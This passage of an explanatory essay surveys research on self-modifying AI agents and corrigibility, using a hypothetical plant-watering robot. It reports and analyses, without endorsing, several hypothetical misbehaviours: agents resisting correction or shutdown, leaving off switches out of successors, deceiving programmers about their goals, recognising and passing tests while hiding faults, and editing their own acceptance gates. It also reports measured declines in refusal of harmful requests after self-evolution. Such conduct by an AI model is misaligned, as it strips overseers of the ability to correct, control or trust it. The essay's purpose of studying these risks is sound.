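Gao and colleagues' method, TRUST, relaxes the requirement by limiting the expected share of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss, instead of the chance that the agent ever accepts such an update. Suppose the share may be at most 10 per cent over 20 rounds. If the agent divides this error budget equally among the rounds, the first test has an error rate of 0.5 per cent. If the agent accepts the first update, the rate for the second test rises to 1 per cent, and after ten accepted updates it is 5.5 per cent. The rate can rise because one bad update among eleven is a much smaller share than one out of one. TRUST also uses a language model to give promising updates a larger part of the error budget before it tests them.

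In experiments, TRUST reduced the average share of inferior updates from 45.59 to 2.78 per cent, and the average maximum drawdown, the largest fall in performance during a run, from 4.96 percentage points to 0.05. Its final scores were higher than those of the other statistical methods tested.

Limiting the share of bad updates does not limit their number. If 5 per cent of accepted updates are bad, an agent that accepts 1,000 will have about 50 bad ones. TRUST also lets its designers set a tolerance for small losses. As with Gandhi's pills, each version is compared only with the one before it, so losses within the tolerance can add up. If the tolerance is one percentage point, 20 updates that each lose just under one point could together lose almost 20 without any of them counting as bad. Wu and colleagues note that earlier research on medical software studied this kind of deterioration,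 called bio-creep.

### Capacity

An agent that changes which patterns it can represent may lose the ability to learn from its data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* describes when this happens in terms of capacity, a measure of how many different patterns a family of predictors can fit. For yes-or-no predictions, the usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family can match every possible combination of answers.

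Suppose the plant robot uses the morning's soil reading to predict whether the soil will be dry by evening. If it can only predict "always yes" or "always no", it can match either answer for one reading, but not different answers for two, so its capacity is 1. If it can also choose a cut-off and predict yes on one side and no on the other, it can match any answers for two different readings. It can't match yes, no, yes for three readings ordered from lowest to highest, so its capacity is 2.

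The paper gives the example of an agent that makes predictions with a polynomial and can raise the degree by one with each edit. A polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times, so the capacity is d + 1. At degree 49, the agent could perfectly match its records for any 50 different readings, even if the answers were coin flips. A perfect record on those 50 days would therefore be no evidence that it can predict the next day's answer.

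A family of predictors is distribution-free learnable if, for any required accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever distribution they come from. The paper's main theorem is that self-modification preserves this learnability if and only if there is a finite bound on the capacity of the whole family of predictors that the agent's way of choosing edits can lead to.

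This family combines the predictors of all those versions, so limiting each version separately isn't enough. Suppose every version of the robot has one fixed rule for making predictions. Each version then has zero capacity, because it can't match both possible answers for even a single reading. But if the robot's edits can lead to any rule, the combined family can match any answers for any number of readings, so its capacity is infinite.

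An agent with a fixed amount of memory always meets the theorem's condition. For example, the one-kilobyte program has at most 2^8192 versions. A family needs at least 2ⁿ predictors to match every combination of answers for n examples, so the capacity can't exceed 8,192. But a family with a large capacity may need more examples than the agent will ever see. An agent that doesn't meet the condition might still learn well from ordinary data, because the theorem covers even the most awkward distributions.

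### A two-part acceptance rule

The paper proposes accepting an edit only if it passes two gates. The designers first choose a family of predictors whose capacity is at most K, and the new version must stay within this family. The new version must also make fewer errors on a validation set, a set of examples that the agent doesn't train on. Its error rate there must be lower by at least

2ε + τ.

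Here τ is the smallest real improvement worth having, and ε is a margin for sampling error. The designers choose ε so that, with high probability, the measured error rate of every predictor in the family is within ε of the true one. The old version may be up to ε better than measured and the new version up to ε worse, but the true error rate has still fallen by at least τ.

Suppose the plant robot has ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, so it requires an improvement of 0.05. Its capacity limit is 6, which allows polynomials up to degree 5. It currently uses degree 2 and has a measured error rate of 0.30.

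An edit that raises the degree to 3 reduces the measured error rate to 0.22. This improvement of 0.08 is large enough, and the capacity of 4 is within the limit, so the robot accepts the edit. The true error rate has fallen by at least 0.04.

Another edit would raise the degree to 9 and reduce the measured error rate from 0.22 to 0.10. The robot rejects it because the new polynomial would have a capacity of 10, which puts it outside the chosen family. The margin of 0.02 applies only to predictors in that family, so the low error rate may just mean that the polynomial happens to fit the validation set.

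The robot also rejects an edit that would raise the degree to 4 and reduce the measured error rate from 0.22 to 0.19. The capacity is low enough, but after allowing for sampling error, the edit could lower the true error rate by as much as 0.07 or raise it by as much as 0.01.

Because the margin covers every predictor in the family at once, the robot can use the same validation set for any number of edits without an error budget. The designers must fix the family and the thresholds before they look at the validation set. They also need a lot of data. Ignoring constant factors, ε is the square root of (K + ln(1/δ))/n, where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the chance that the margin fails. With δ = 0.05, an ε of 0.02 requires about 22,500 examples when K = 6 and about 157,500 when K = 60.

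The rule also limits the total number of accepted edits, since each one reduces the true error rate by at least τ. If the robot starts with a true error rate of 0.30 and the best predictor in the family has a rate of 0.10, the robot can accept at most 20 edits.

These guarantees fail if the agent can edit the gates, and it may well have a reason to do so when they block edits it rates highly. The paper suggests keeping the gates fixed, enforcing them from outside, or requiring that every edit to them preserve the same limit on capacity. A rule for editing the gates would itself need protection, and the paper does not claim to solve this regress.

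### Gains on failed tasks and losses on the rest

A coding agent usually edits itself in response to failures, and an edit that fixes one failure may break something that used to work. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out when such an edit is still worth adopting. A harness is everything around the language model that makes it an agent, including its prompts, code and tools. In their theory, the agent edits its harness but not the language model.

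Let Z be the share of tasks on which the agent now fails, and let L be the amount that an edit adds to the average score by improving those tasks. Suppose the edit changes scores on the other tasks by an average of at most δ, in either direction. (This δ is not an error budget.) In the worst case, all of those changes are losses, so the overall gain is at least

L − (1−Z)δ.

If the agent fails 40 per cent of tasks and an edit raises its average score on these by 0.2, then L is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If its average score on the other tasks changes by at most 0.05, the largest possible loss is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the edit raises the overall average score by at least 0.05. If that change could be as large as 0.15, the largest possible loss would be 0.09, and the edit might lower the overall average score.

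The agent can only estimate these quantities, so the acceptance rule assumes that every estimate is wrong in the least favourable direction. If each of the three estimates in the example could be off by 0.01, the guaranteed gain would fall from 0.05 to about 0.033. As long as the errors stay within their margins, the guaranteed gains of successive edits add up, even though each edit depends on the ones before it. The agent has to collect new reference data after adopting an edit because its set of failures has changed.

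The rule becomes harder to satisfy as the agent improves, because there are fewer failures left to fix and more working tasks to damage. Suppose every task scores 1 or 0, δ is 0.05 and estimation errors add another 0.03. The rule then cannot accept any edit once the agent fails fewer than about 8 per cent of tasks. Cai and colleagues show that a rule that counts only losses on the other tasks, instead of all changes, can still accept edits beyond this point.

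In another constructed case, the agent adopts a real improvement and then can't produce any more acceptable edits. This happens because each version has to make the next edit, but the rule for accepting edits tests only how well a version does its tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. At each iteration, the system picks an agent from its archive as a parent. The parent analyzes records of its attempts at a benchmark of programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. This produces a new agent, which the system tests on the benchmark.

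One edit can change anything in the agent's code, including its tools, prompts and workflow. The underlying language model stays the same, and so do the benchmark, the archive and the procedure for choosing parents, which are outside the code that an agent may edit.

A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it does not outscore its parent. It needs to be able to edit code to become a parent itself. The system is more likely to select parents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of selection. A mediocre agent can therefore lead to a good one many iterations later. In Maynard Smith's word game, a player with such an archive could return to CORD after finding that another route was closed.

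The system ran for 80 iterations, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, making the edits. The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in existing software projects. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents added better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a procedure for reviewing their own work. Because the archive branches, the best agent contains only some of the 80 edits.

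The best of many scores tends to be too high because of luck. Suppose none of the edits had any effect and all 80 new agents could really solve 20 per cent of tasks. If each one attempted a random sample of 200 tasks, the best would still score about 27 per cent. Luck on this scale could account for only a small part of the rise to 50 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without some of its features. Progress was slower when the original agent made all the edits, and when each edit had to start from the latest version instead of any agent in the archive. These results suggest that accumulated edits made the agents better at editing, and that the archive helped them keep improving after edits that led to no further gains.

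### Later self-editing systems

SICA (2025), another coding agent, also edits its entire Python codebase. Zhang and colleagues say it differs from the Darwin Gödel Machine mainly in that it keeps no open-ended archive, which makes it more likely to get stuck with a version that no single edit improves.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) changes how the system chooses parents. It judges an agent by the combined results of its descendants instead of by its own score alone, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains. This is closer to the original Gödel machine, which also took later edits into account. Live-SWE-Agent (2025) edits its own tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

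The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) puts this procedure into the code that the agent can edit. A hyperagent contains a part that does tasks and a part that makes edits, and one edit may change both. The language model, the tasks and the scoring stay fixed, and in the main experiments so does the procedure for choosing parents.

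Hyperagents improved on Polyglot about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, although the first hyperagent was not specially designed for programming. They also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Some added a lasting memory and a way to track performance across versions. When the researchers moved hyperagents from these two areas to grading mathematics, the hyperagents were still good at producing better agents, and nearly all of this benefit came from the part that makes edits.

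These results show that edits to the editing procedure can accumulate and remain useful in a new area, but not that improvement speeds up as it continues. *Hyperagents* notes that the experiments were finite and used fixed tasks, and it does not claim to have shown unbounded or self-accelerating progress.

### Measured losses of safety

An agent that scores higher on programming tasks may no longer refuse to write malicious software. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of several self-improving agents before and after they changed. One of them, SEAgent, operates a computer and trains on increasingly difficult tasks, which it chooses based on its recent failures. SE-Agent, a separate system, writes code and keeps a memory of strategies that worked.

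| Agent | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | The language model's parameters | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| SE-Agent | The memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| SE-Agent | The memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% |

Shao and colleagues tested SEAgent on RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky situations for agents that use computers. The original agent refused harmful instructions and avoided fake websites designed to steal information, but the retrained agent did neither. Under the convention of Everitt and colleagues, this retraining counts as learning rather than self-modification, but the retrained agent was still less safe to use.

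SE-Agent spent three rounds working on ordinary programming problems and summarizing what it had learned. It could then consult these summaries when it received requests for harmful code. Its language model's parameters stayed the same, so an inspector who checked only the parameters would have found no change.

These comparisons show only the start and the end, so Shao and colleagues tracked what happened in between. They trained two language models for 200 steps on programming tasks that the models had set for themselves, and measured every ten steps how often the models responded safely to harmful requests. Safety declined gradually in both. This is better evidence of drift than a single before-and-after comparison, but it does not show that self-set tasks caused the decline, since further training on tasks chosen by people might have had a similar effect.

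An acceptance test could easily miss losses like these. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful, and refusing it counts as a success. If an edit lowers the share of harmful requests that the agent refuses from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, the agent's average score falls by only 0.45 percentage points. If the same edit also raises the success rate on all other requests by half a point, the average still improves. An error budget wouldn't help, because the edit is an improvement by the test's own measure. The edit would fail a separate requirement that the refusal rate for harmful requests must not decline.

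Even a separate safety test covers only the agent's current version. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) make this objection to behavioural tests in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, arguing that the safety of a self-modifying agent depends on what it becomes after further edits. The chain of policies that watered perfectly for 688 steps would have passed such a test at each step.

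### Undoing one change but not its effects

If a test reveals a problem, the obvious response is to restore an earlier version of the agent. Tallam (2026) tried this in *Layered Mutability* with an agent that had a memory and a written description of its own character. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for brief, decisive answers, and let the agent build up memories of users who liked speed and confidence. He then restored the original description but kept the memories.

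Another language model scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 with the original description and 7.0 after the change. When Tallam restored the original description, the score fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the change remained ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). The gardener had the same problem when she reinstalled the robot's program but left the schedule on its whiteboard.

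The experiment used only one family of language models and five test tasks, so the exact figure may not mean much. More generally, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that a flaw introduced into a self-modifying coding agent at one step often persists through later ones.

### Models that help to write their successors

AI developers also use their current models to build the next ones, which counts as self-modification if it changes how the next model acts. Roesner and Kohno note that Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes a substantial part of its own later versions, with people reviewing the code. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September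 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the second relies on ratings made by its models. Neither figure measures how much Claude's contributions change the next model's behaviour.

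## An agent that accepts correction between changes

Tětek and colleagues derive their exponential loss on the assumption that nobody repairs the agent along the way. But the gardener may notice that her robot has started to overwater and fix its program before the next edit builds on the fault. Acceptance tests keep some bad edits out, and correction can remove those that get through. If people correct an agent fast enough, its errors need not accumulate, however often it edits itself. This is the best reply to the worry about long series of small changes, but it works only if the agent lets people correct it.

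### A broad basin of attraction

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that an agent can be corrigible, or disposed to accept correction, without sharing its overseer's preferences exactly. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a post that criticizes this argument, quotes his reasoning. Even an agent that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly knows that she would like the next version to know them better. A corrigible agent therefore prefers to build successors that share her preferences more closely than it does.

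The robot with the fixed goal of moist soil refused to let the gardener change that goal, even though the pot contained a cactus. A corrigible robot might also start by believing that she wants moist soil. But it is trying to do what she wants, so when she offers it a program that waters less, it installs the program. It might also ask her what kind of plant is in the pot before it writes its next version.

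A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same state. Christiano claims that corrigible agents have a broad basin, so designers only need to get close enough. He compares a series of such agents to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, who are in much less danger than people on a balance beam. Max Harms proposes a variant in which the agent's basic goal is to empower the person in charge without manipulating them. He expects almost-corrigible agents to help people make them more corrigible, because such agents do not protect their present goals.

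The argument doesn't specify how close is close enough or how quickly people must repair faults. A simple model, invented for illustration, makes both quantities explicit. Neither Christiano nor Harms proposes it.

### Constant correction

Let *e* be the robot's error, where 0 means that it does exactly what the gardener wants and 1 means that nothing is left of her goals. Each edit adds a new error, ε, and correction removes a share, *c*, of the error already there:

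next error = *e* + ε − *ce*.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and *c* = 0.1. The first edit raises the error from 0 to 0.01, and the second raises it to 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.019. Each later edit raises it by less, so the error is about 0.065 after ten edits and 0.099 after fifty. It levels off at 0.1, where correction removes the 0.01 that each edit adds. Without correction, it would reach 1 after 100 edits. In general, the error with correction levels off at ε/*c*.

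A robot that starts with an error of 0.5 also ends up near 0.1, because correction at first removes five times as much error as each edit adds. This fits Christiano's claim that the starting point matters little. But the error never disappears, and a gardener who can't accept 0.1 needs edits that add less error or more correction between them.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a similar equation in continuous time. Drift removes a share of the agent's alignment, and human oversight restores a share of what is missing. With rates of 0.01 for drift and 0.1 for oversight, alignment settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91 per cent. If oversight stops, alignment halves about every 69 units of time.

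There is some evidence of such a balance in language models. *Drift No More?* (2025) examines how far a model's behaviour diverges from that of a reference policy during a long conversation. In the experiments, the divergence fluctuated around a limited level rather than growing with every turn. The paper describes this with a recurrence in which reminders reduce the divergence. However, an edit can change how an agent responds to correction, unlike a conversation, which doesn't rewrite the model.

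### When error weakens correction

Suppose the robot resists correction more as its error grows. With an error of 0.3, for example, it accepts only 70 per cent of the correction that it would accept with no error. The recurrence becomes

next error = *e* + ε − *ce*(1−*e*).

The error stays the same when ε = *ce*(1−*e*). With ε = 0.01 and *c* = 0.1, this happens when the error is about 0.11 or 0.89. A robot's error settles near 0.11 if it starts below 0.89, but grows with each edit if it starts above 0.89. For example, the next edit lowers an error of 0.85 to 0.847, but raises an error of 0.95 to 0.955, and that error passes 1 at the eighth edit.

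The basin in this example is broad, but it shrinks quickly as edits get worse:

| Error added by each edit | Level with constant correction | Level with weakening correction | Error grows from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.024 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.030 | 0.30 | None | Any level |

The last row follows because *e*(1−*e*) has a maximum of 1/4, at *e* = 1/2. Correction can therefore remove at most *c*/4 per edit, or 0.025 here. If each edit adds more than that, there is no stable level, and the error grows whatever its starting value.

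The decline may be hard to recognize. With ε = 0.03, the error takes a little over 100 edits to go from 0 to 1, compared with 34 if nobody corrects the robot. Around the halfway point, the error grows by only 0.005 per edit, so a gardener checking the robot then might think the error was leveling off.

One bad edit can move a robot out of even a broad basin. A robot at 0.11 would need a jump of about 0.78 to leave, 78 times the usual error. But a small change to a program could plausibly cause a jump that large, since flipping a single bit made the robot water only moist soil.

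### Faults that nobody can see

Correction also works only on faults that somebody notices. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes this its main objection. Developers test an agent, find problems and fix them, but many problems may remain when they can no longer find any.

The post compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship when you can only test it on a lake. You can find leaks and high drag there and fix them one by one, but you can't see what a storm would do to the ship after ten years at sea. To prepare for that, you need a theory of waves and wear that explains how the ocean differs from the lake. For an AI system, the equivalent of that storm might come after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims.

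One of the post's examples is an agent that seeks the approval of an imagined overseer, but only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. As the agent learns, it consults the overseer less often and eventually stops. Its developers see good behaviour in early tests, and the agent may not foresee the change any better than they do. Retraining the agent on examples of bad behaviour may remove the behaviour, which is the evidence of a problem, without removing its cause.

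In the simple model, suppose that a tenth of the error from each edit is invisible and that correction stays constant. The visible error settles at 0.009/0.1 = 0.09. The hidden error grows by 0.001 per edit, so it exceeds the visible error after 90 edits and reaches 1 after 1,000. Correction therefore makes the decline ten times slower but does not stop it. The hidden faults would be much less dangerous if they became visible while the robot still accepted correction.

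Defenders of gradual improvement reply that better tests and tools for inspecting a model's internals will catch more faults. The post's author agrees that these help, but expects the benefit to level off quickly. Another proposal is to keep testing and retraining the agent as it gradually becomes more capable. The author answers that a capable agent that no longer wanted correction could recognize the tests and pass them.

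The author concludes that this route to corrigible AI is "near guaranteed to fail", which is a much stronger claim than the argument supports. The author reached it by imagining many flaws that tests would miss and judging roughly how likely each one is, and admits that this method could overestimate the risk. But Christiano's argument does not show that nearly all faults will be visible either, and who is right depends largely on the share that stays hidden.

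### Agents that resist correction

An agent that preserves its goals has a reason to prevent correction altogether. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) adds that such an agent may deceive its programmers. If it learns that they meant to give it a different goal, it has an incentive to make them believe it already has that goal.

Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalized for deception would search for ways to influence its programmers that don't meet the definition of deception. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Instead, they want an agent that has no incentive to resist correction.

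Christiano replies that a corrigible agent's goal already refers to what its overseer wants, so accepting her corrections serves that goal. This works for mistakes about what she wants, but not necessarily for mistakes in how the agent defines what she wants. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximizes people's internal satisfaction. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people by turning it off.

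An agent that sought its overseer's approval for each action might avoid this, since she would not approve of the drugs. Christiano's proposal includes agents of this kind. But this may be less reliable if the agent predicts what she would approve of instead of seeking her actual approval, because its predictions may become less accurate as it changes.

### Passing the off switch to a successor

An agent can be corrected over many edits only if every version of it stays corrigible. Soares and colleagues list as one requirement that an agent create only successors that also obey shutdown commands. They show that a promising design fails to meet this requirement.

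In one model, the agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its goal is to shut down if they press the button, and otherwise it has its normal goal. The difficulty is deciding how highly to score shutting down compared with achieving the normal goal. If shutting down scores too low, the agent has a reason to stop the programmers from pressing the button, and if it scores too high, the agent has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

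Stuart Armstrong's method, called utility indifference, adds a correction so that the agent expects the same value either way. In the version that Soares and colleagues study, the amount added after a press is

(expected normal score if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown score if somebody does).

The agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, and it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. But it also won't give up anything to make its successors shut down when someone presses the button.

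Suppose the plant robot is writing software for a pump. It expects a normal score of 9 if it leaves out the off switch and 8.99 if it includes one, because adding the switch takes time. If the gardener presses the button, the shutdown score is 1 when the pump stops and −100 when it keeps running.

| Pump | Normal score | Shutdown score | Amount added | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without off switch | 9 | −100 | 109 | 9 |
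| With off switch | 8.99 | 1 | 7.99 | 8.99 |

The robot expects 9 without the switch and 8.99 with it, whether or not the gardener presses the button, so it leaves out the switch. A penalty of a million instead of 100 would change nothing, because the correction would compensate the robot for that too. Soares and colleagues prove this in general and point out that it also applies when the agent rewrites its own code. Over a long series of edits, the agent might remove its shutdown code the first time keeping it was slightly inconvenient.

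The method also gives the agent a strange reason to press its own button. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent calculates its value from the cases where the button isn't pressed, so it now expects 10.

Soares and colleagues had no solution. They note that even the requirement is unclear, because nobody has specified how much an agent should sacrifice to keep its successors corrigible. An agent that put this goal above all others might spend all its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

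### Giving the agent a reason to pass it on

Later work tries to make the agent protect its own corrigibility. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to an agent that maximizes utility. The layer removes the agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals, and the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. Holtman proves that this works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, outside forces may be strong enough to break the layer. An environment like Orseau and Ring's, which can rewrite any part of the agent, may well be hostile in this sense.

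*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses successors by adding a penalty to an ordinary goal. The penalty applies when the agent creates agents that are not recursively corrigible. An agent is recursively corrigible if it and all its descendants accept correction. The method also lets the agent reject updates to itself and to all its descendants. This removes a reason to build agents that can't be updated, even though it sounds like the opposite of corrigibility. Without this ability, the plant robot would have a reason to build a pump that the gardener can't update, because it couldn't otherwise stop her from updating the pump.

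The paper then transforms the goal so that the agent accepts updates anyway. Its theorem is that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and, under a further condition, that the agent performs as well as before when nobody requests an update. The penalty now makes it worthwhile for the agent to give something up to keep its successors correctable, which removes the objection that it would never do so. But the theorem applies to optimal policies, and an agent that chooses slightly badly might still build a successor that is slightly less corrigible than itself.

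### Five values in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does allow for an agent that chooses imperfectly. The agent has five utility functions instead of one. The first rewards it for waiting for human approval, the second for keeping the off switch working, the third for telling the truth, and the fourth for avoiding large or irreversible effects. Only the fifth rewards it for doing its task. The agent multiplies each of the five scores by a weight and adds the results, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that safety takes priority over the task.

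Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. If the agent waits for approval, its lowest possible total is 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, which it gets by lying, having the largest possible impact and doing its task as badly as possible. If it acts without approval, its highest possible total is −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, which it gets by being truthful, having no unwanted impact and doing its task perfectly. Waiting is therefore always better in a single round.

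The agent can also create further agents. Nayebi requires these to be corrigible too, but in his main theorem about many rounds he ensures this by assuming that every new agent inherits the five values exactly. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent free to choose its successor's values would choose these five.

In a revised version published in February 2026, Nayebi adds a penalty for changing the values or getting someone else to change them. The penalty compares what the agent does with what would have happened if it had done nothing, so it also discourages the agent from blocking a change the gardener was about to make. The penalty is part of the fourth utility function, so it ranks below approval, the off switch and honesty, but above the task.

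### A guarantee that weakens with every round

Nayebi's theorem limits the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or has an irreversible effect during T rounds. If it has the right values and plans perfectly, the chance is zero. Otherwise, the limit is

EC(1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)).

E combines the errors in the agent's planning and in its learned values, and C depends on the safety margins that the weights provide. Each term in the sum is 1/γ times the one before, so the limit grows exponentially with the number of rounds. As in the theorem of Tětek and colleagues, this happens because Nayebi measures the planning error from the first round.

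The growth is especially fast because the theorem only works for agents that care very little about the future. A safety violation might lead to high rewards in later rounds, so the safety margin in one round has to outweigh all the later reward that could follow from a violation. Nayebi calculates that, even in the best case, suitable weights exist only if the discount factor γ is below 1/3.

The real limit on γ seems to be lower. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects cannot exceed the fourth weight. The first three weights are larger than the fourth, so the largest possible score in one round is more than four times the fourth weight. Nayebi requires each margin to exceed 2γ/(1−γ) times this score, which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. Including the condition on the first margin lowers this limit to 1/11. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but does not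 calculate what guarantee would remain.

With γ = 0.05, the sum is 168,421 for five rounds and about 539 billion for ten. Keeping the chance of failure below one per cent for five rounds would require an EC below about six in a hundred million. An agent that edits itself hundreds of times would need either almost no error or frequent outside correction.

Two further guarantees in the theorem are also weaker than they sound. One concerns a gradual loss of human control, measured from 0 to 1. If the agent has avoided all the listed failures, the chance that this loss ever exceeds one half over T rounds is at most exp(−1/(8T)), or about 99 per cent for ten rounds. The other is that people are better off with the agent than if they had shut it down at the start. Nayebi notes that this requires the expected task score in every round to be at least the highest possible score. Even then, his formula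 allows no error.

### What nobody can decide in advance

Nayebi also considers an agent whose values an attacker has overwritten. He proves that no program can correctly decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

The proof uses the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed no program can solve: deciding, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose the plant robot runs some program P in the background and disables its off switch if P ever stops. A method that could always tell whether a robot would stay corrigible could also tell, for every P, whether it stops, which is impossible. Nayebi extends the result to several proposed methods in which AI systems help people oversee other AI systems.

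The result rules out any single method for checking all agents, but designers can still restrict themselves to agents they know how to check. For example, it is easy to prove that a robot with no means of reaching its off switch will never disable it. Self-modification makes this restriction harder to maintain, because an agent might start within the restricted class and later edit itself out of it.

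Another option is to check only a limited number of steps. Nayebi claims that a program can do this efficiently, even while keeping the agent's code and its users' data private. The program runs the agent many times in simulation, adds random noise to the results for privacy, and classifies the agent as safe if the estimated rate of violations is below a quarter.

The claim is too strong for agents or environments that involve chance. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation within the chosen number of steps. But an agent with a ten per cent chance of a violation would usually pass the test, because its estimated violation rate would be well below a quarter. The test is more convincing if the agent and its environment are deterministic, since every run then has the same result.

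Even a perfect check covers only a limited number of steps, so a robot that disables its off switch at step 689 would pass a check of its first 600 steps. The gardener could run a new check at step 600, starting from the robot as modified by then, and would find the problem while the off switch still worked.

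## What worst-case assumptions can and cannot show

A gardener who checks her robot every few hundred steps has to guess how it might modify itself between checks. Everitt et al. and Tětek et al. avoid such guesses by assuming the agent can make any modification at any step, though no real agent can. Everitt et al. argue that it would be hard to keep a highly intelligent agent from discovering ways to modify itself, so an agent that doesn't want to is the more robust solution. To show that an agent will refuse every harmful modification, they have to assume that every modification is available to it.

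*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a post about the different reasons for assuming that things will go badly, credits Mary Phuong with distinguishing between believing that things will go badly and choosing to work on the cases in which they do. Nobody expects a robot to be able to turn itself into any program overnight, but researchers study that case because what they prove about it may also hold for weaker agents.

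### Ability, errors, environment and time

An analysis can assume the worst about the agent's ability, its errors, its environment or how long it runs. The chain of policies that waters for 688 steps and then stops for ever, with γ = 0.99 and a tolerance ε of 0.1, combines all four assumptions.

The robot has unlimited ability because it can choose any policy on an endless list. A weaker robot might only be able to change how much water it pours.

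The tolerance limits the size of errors but not where they occur, and the robot uses all of it on one collapse, at the earliest step the tolerance allows. When Tětek and colleagues studied random errors of knowledge, they kept the limit on size but no longer put each error where it would do the most harm.

The environment is also as bad as possible, because the robot gets no reward whenever it waits. In a garden where rain did nine-tenths of the watering, the collapse would reduce its reward by a tenth as much.

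Finally, the robot collapses only if it runs for long enough. If the gardener retires it at step 100, it has not yet collapsed, and the bound on its expected loss has risen only from 0.1 to 0.27. Tětek and colleagues note that even a guarantee that eventually fails can be useful over short and medium periods.

Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues makes worst-case assumptions about ability and time, and it covers any environment that meets its conditions. But it also assumes that the agent never makes an error of choice, which is the best case.

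### Guarantees for weaker agents

A guarantee covers every series of modifications the agent could choose, so it also covers a weaker agent that can choose only some of them. In the extreme case, the agent has only one policy to choose from, and the model of Everitt and colleagues reduces to the standard model without self-modification.

Suppose the gardener locks the robot's program except for one number from 0 to 10, which sets how much water it pours. The robot can raise or lower this number by one at each step. For an unlimited 0.1-optimizer, the expected loss from step 230 onwards is at most about 1 out of 100. The unlimited robot could have imitated any series of settings, so the same bound applies to the locked robot, even if the gardener doesn't know what the settings do.

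She does have to measure the tolerance the same way for both robots. Suppose the best setting pours slightly too little and is worth only 99 out of 100. A robot that always chose this setting would be perfect when measured against its other options, but by the theorem's standard it would be a 1-optimizer, and the limit at step 230 would be 10 instead of 1.

The limit may also be far too cautious. If even the worst setting earned half the maximum, the locked robot could never lose more than 50, but a theorem about unlimited agents cannot account for this.

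### Failures for weaker agents

One harmful series of modifications is enough to prove that an unlimited agent can fail. A weaker agent can fail in the same way only if it can follow that series or another that is equally bad.

Suppose a lock forces the robot to water at least every other step but leaves it free to change everything else. The robot can no longer stop watering altogether, so the complete collapse is ruled out. But it could water at every step for 619 steps and then only at every other step, and it would lose about 50 out of 100 from then on. This smaller failure can come earlier than the complete collapse because it needs less discounting to fit within the tolerance of 0.1.

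A limit on the size of each edit may not prevent the whole chain. Suppose the robot's program is fixed except for ten bits, which number its versions, and it can flip only one bit per step. These bits are its only record of the past. Versions 1 to 688 water and switch to the next version, while version 689 waits and leaves itself unchanged.

With ordinary binary numbers, the robot gets stuck almost at once, because going from 1 to 2 means changing 01 to 10, which takes two flips. But engineers have long used another way of numbering, called Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers always differ in one bit. With three bits, the order is

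000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.

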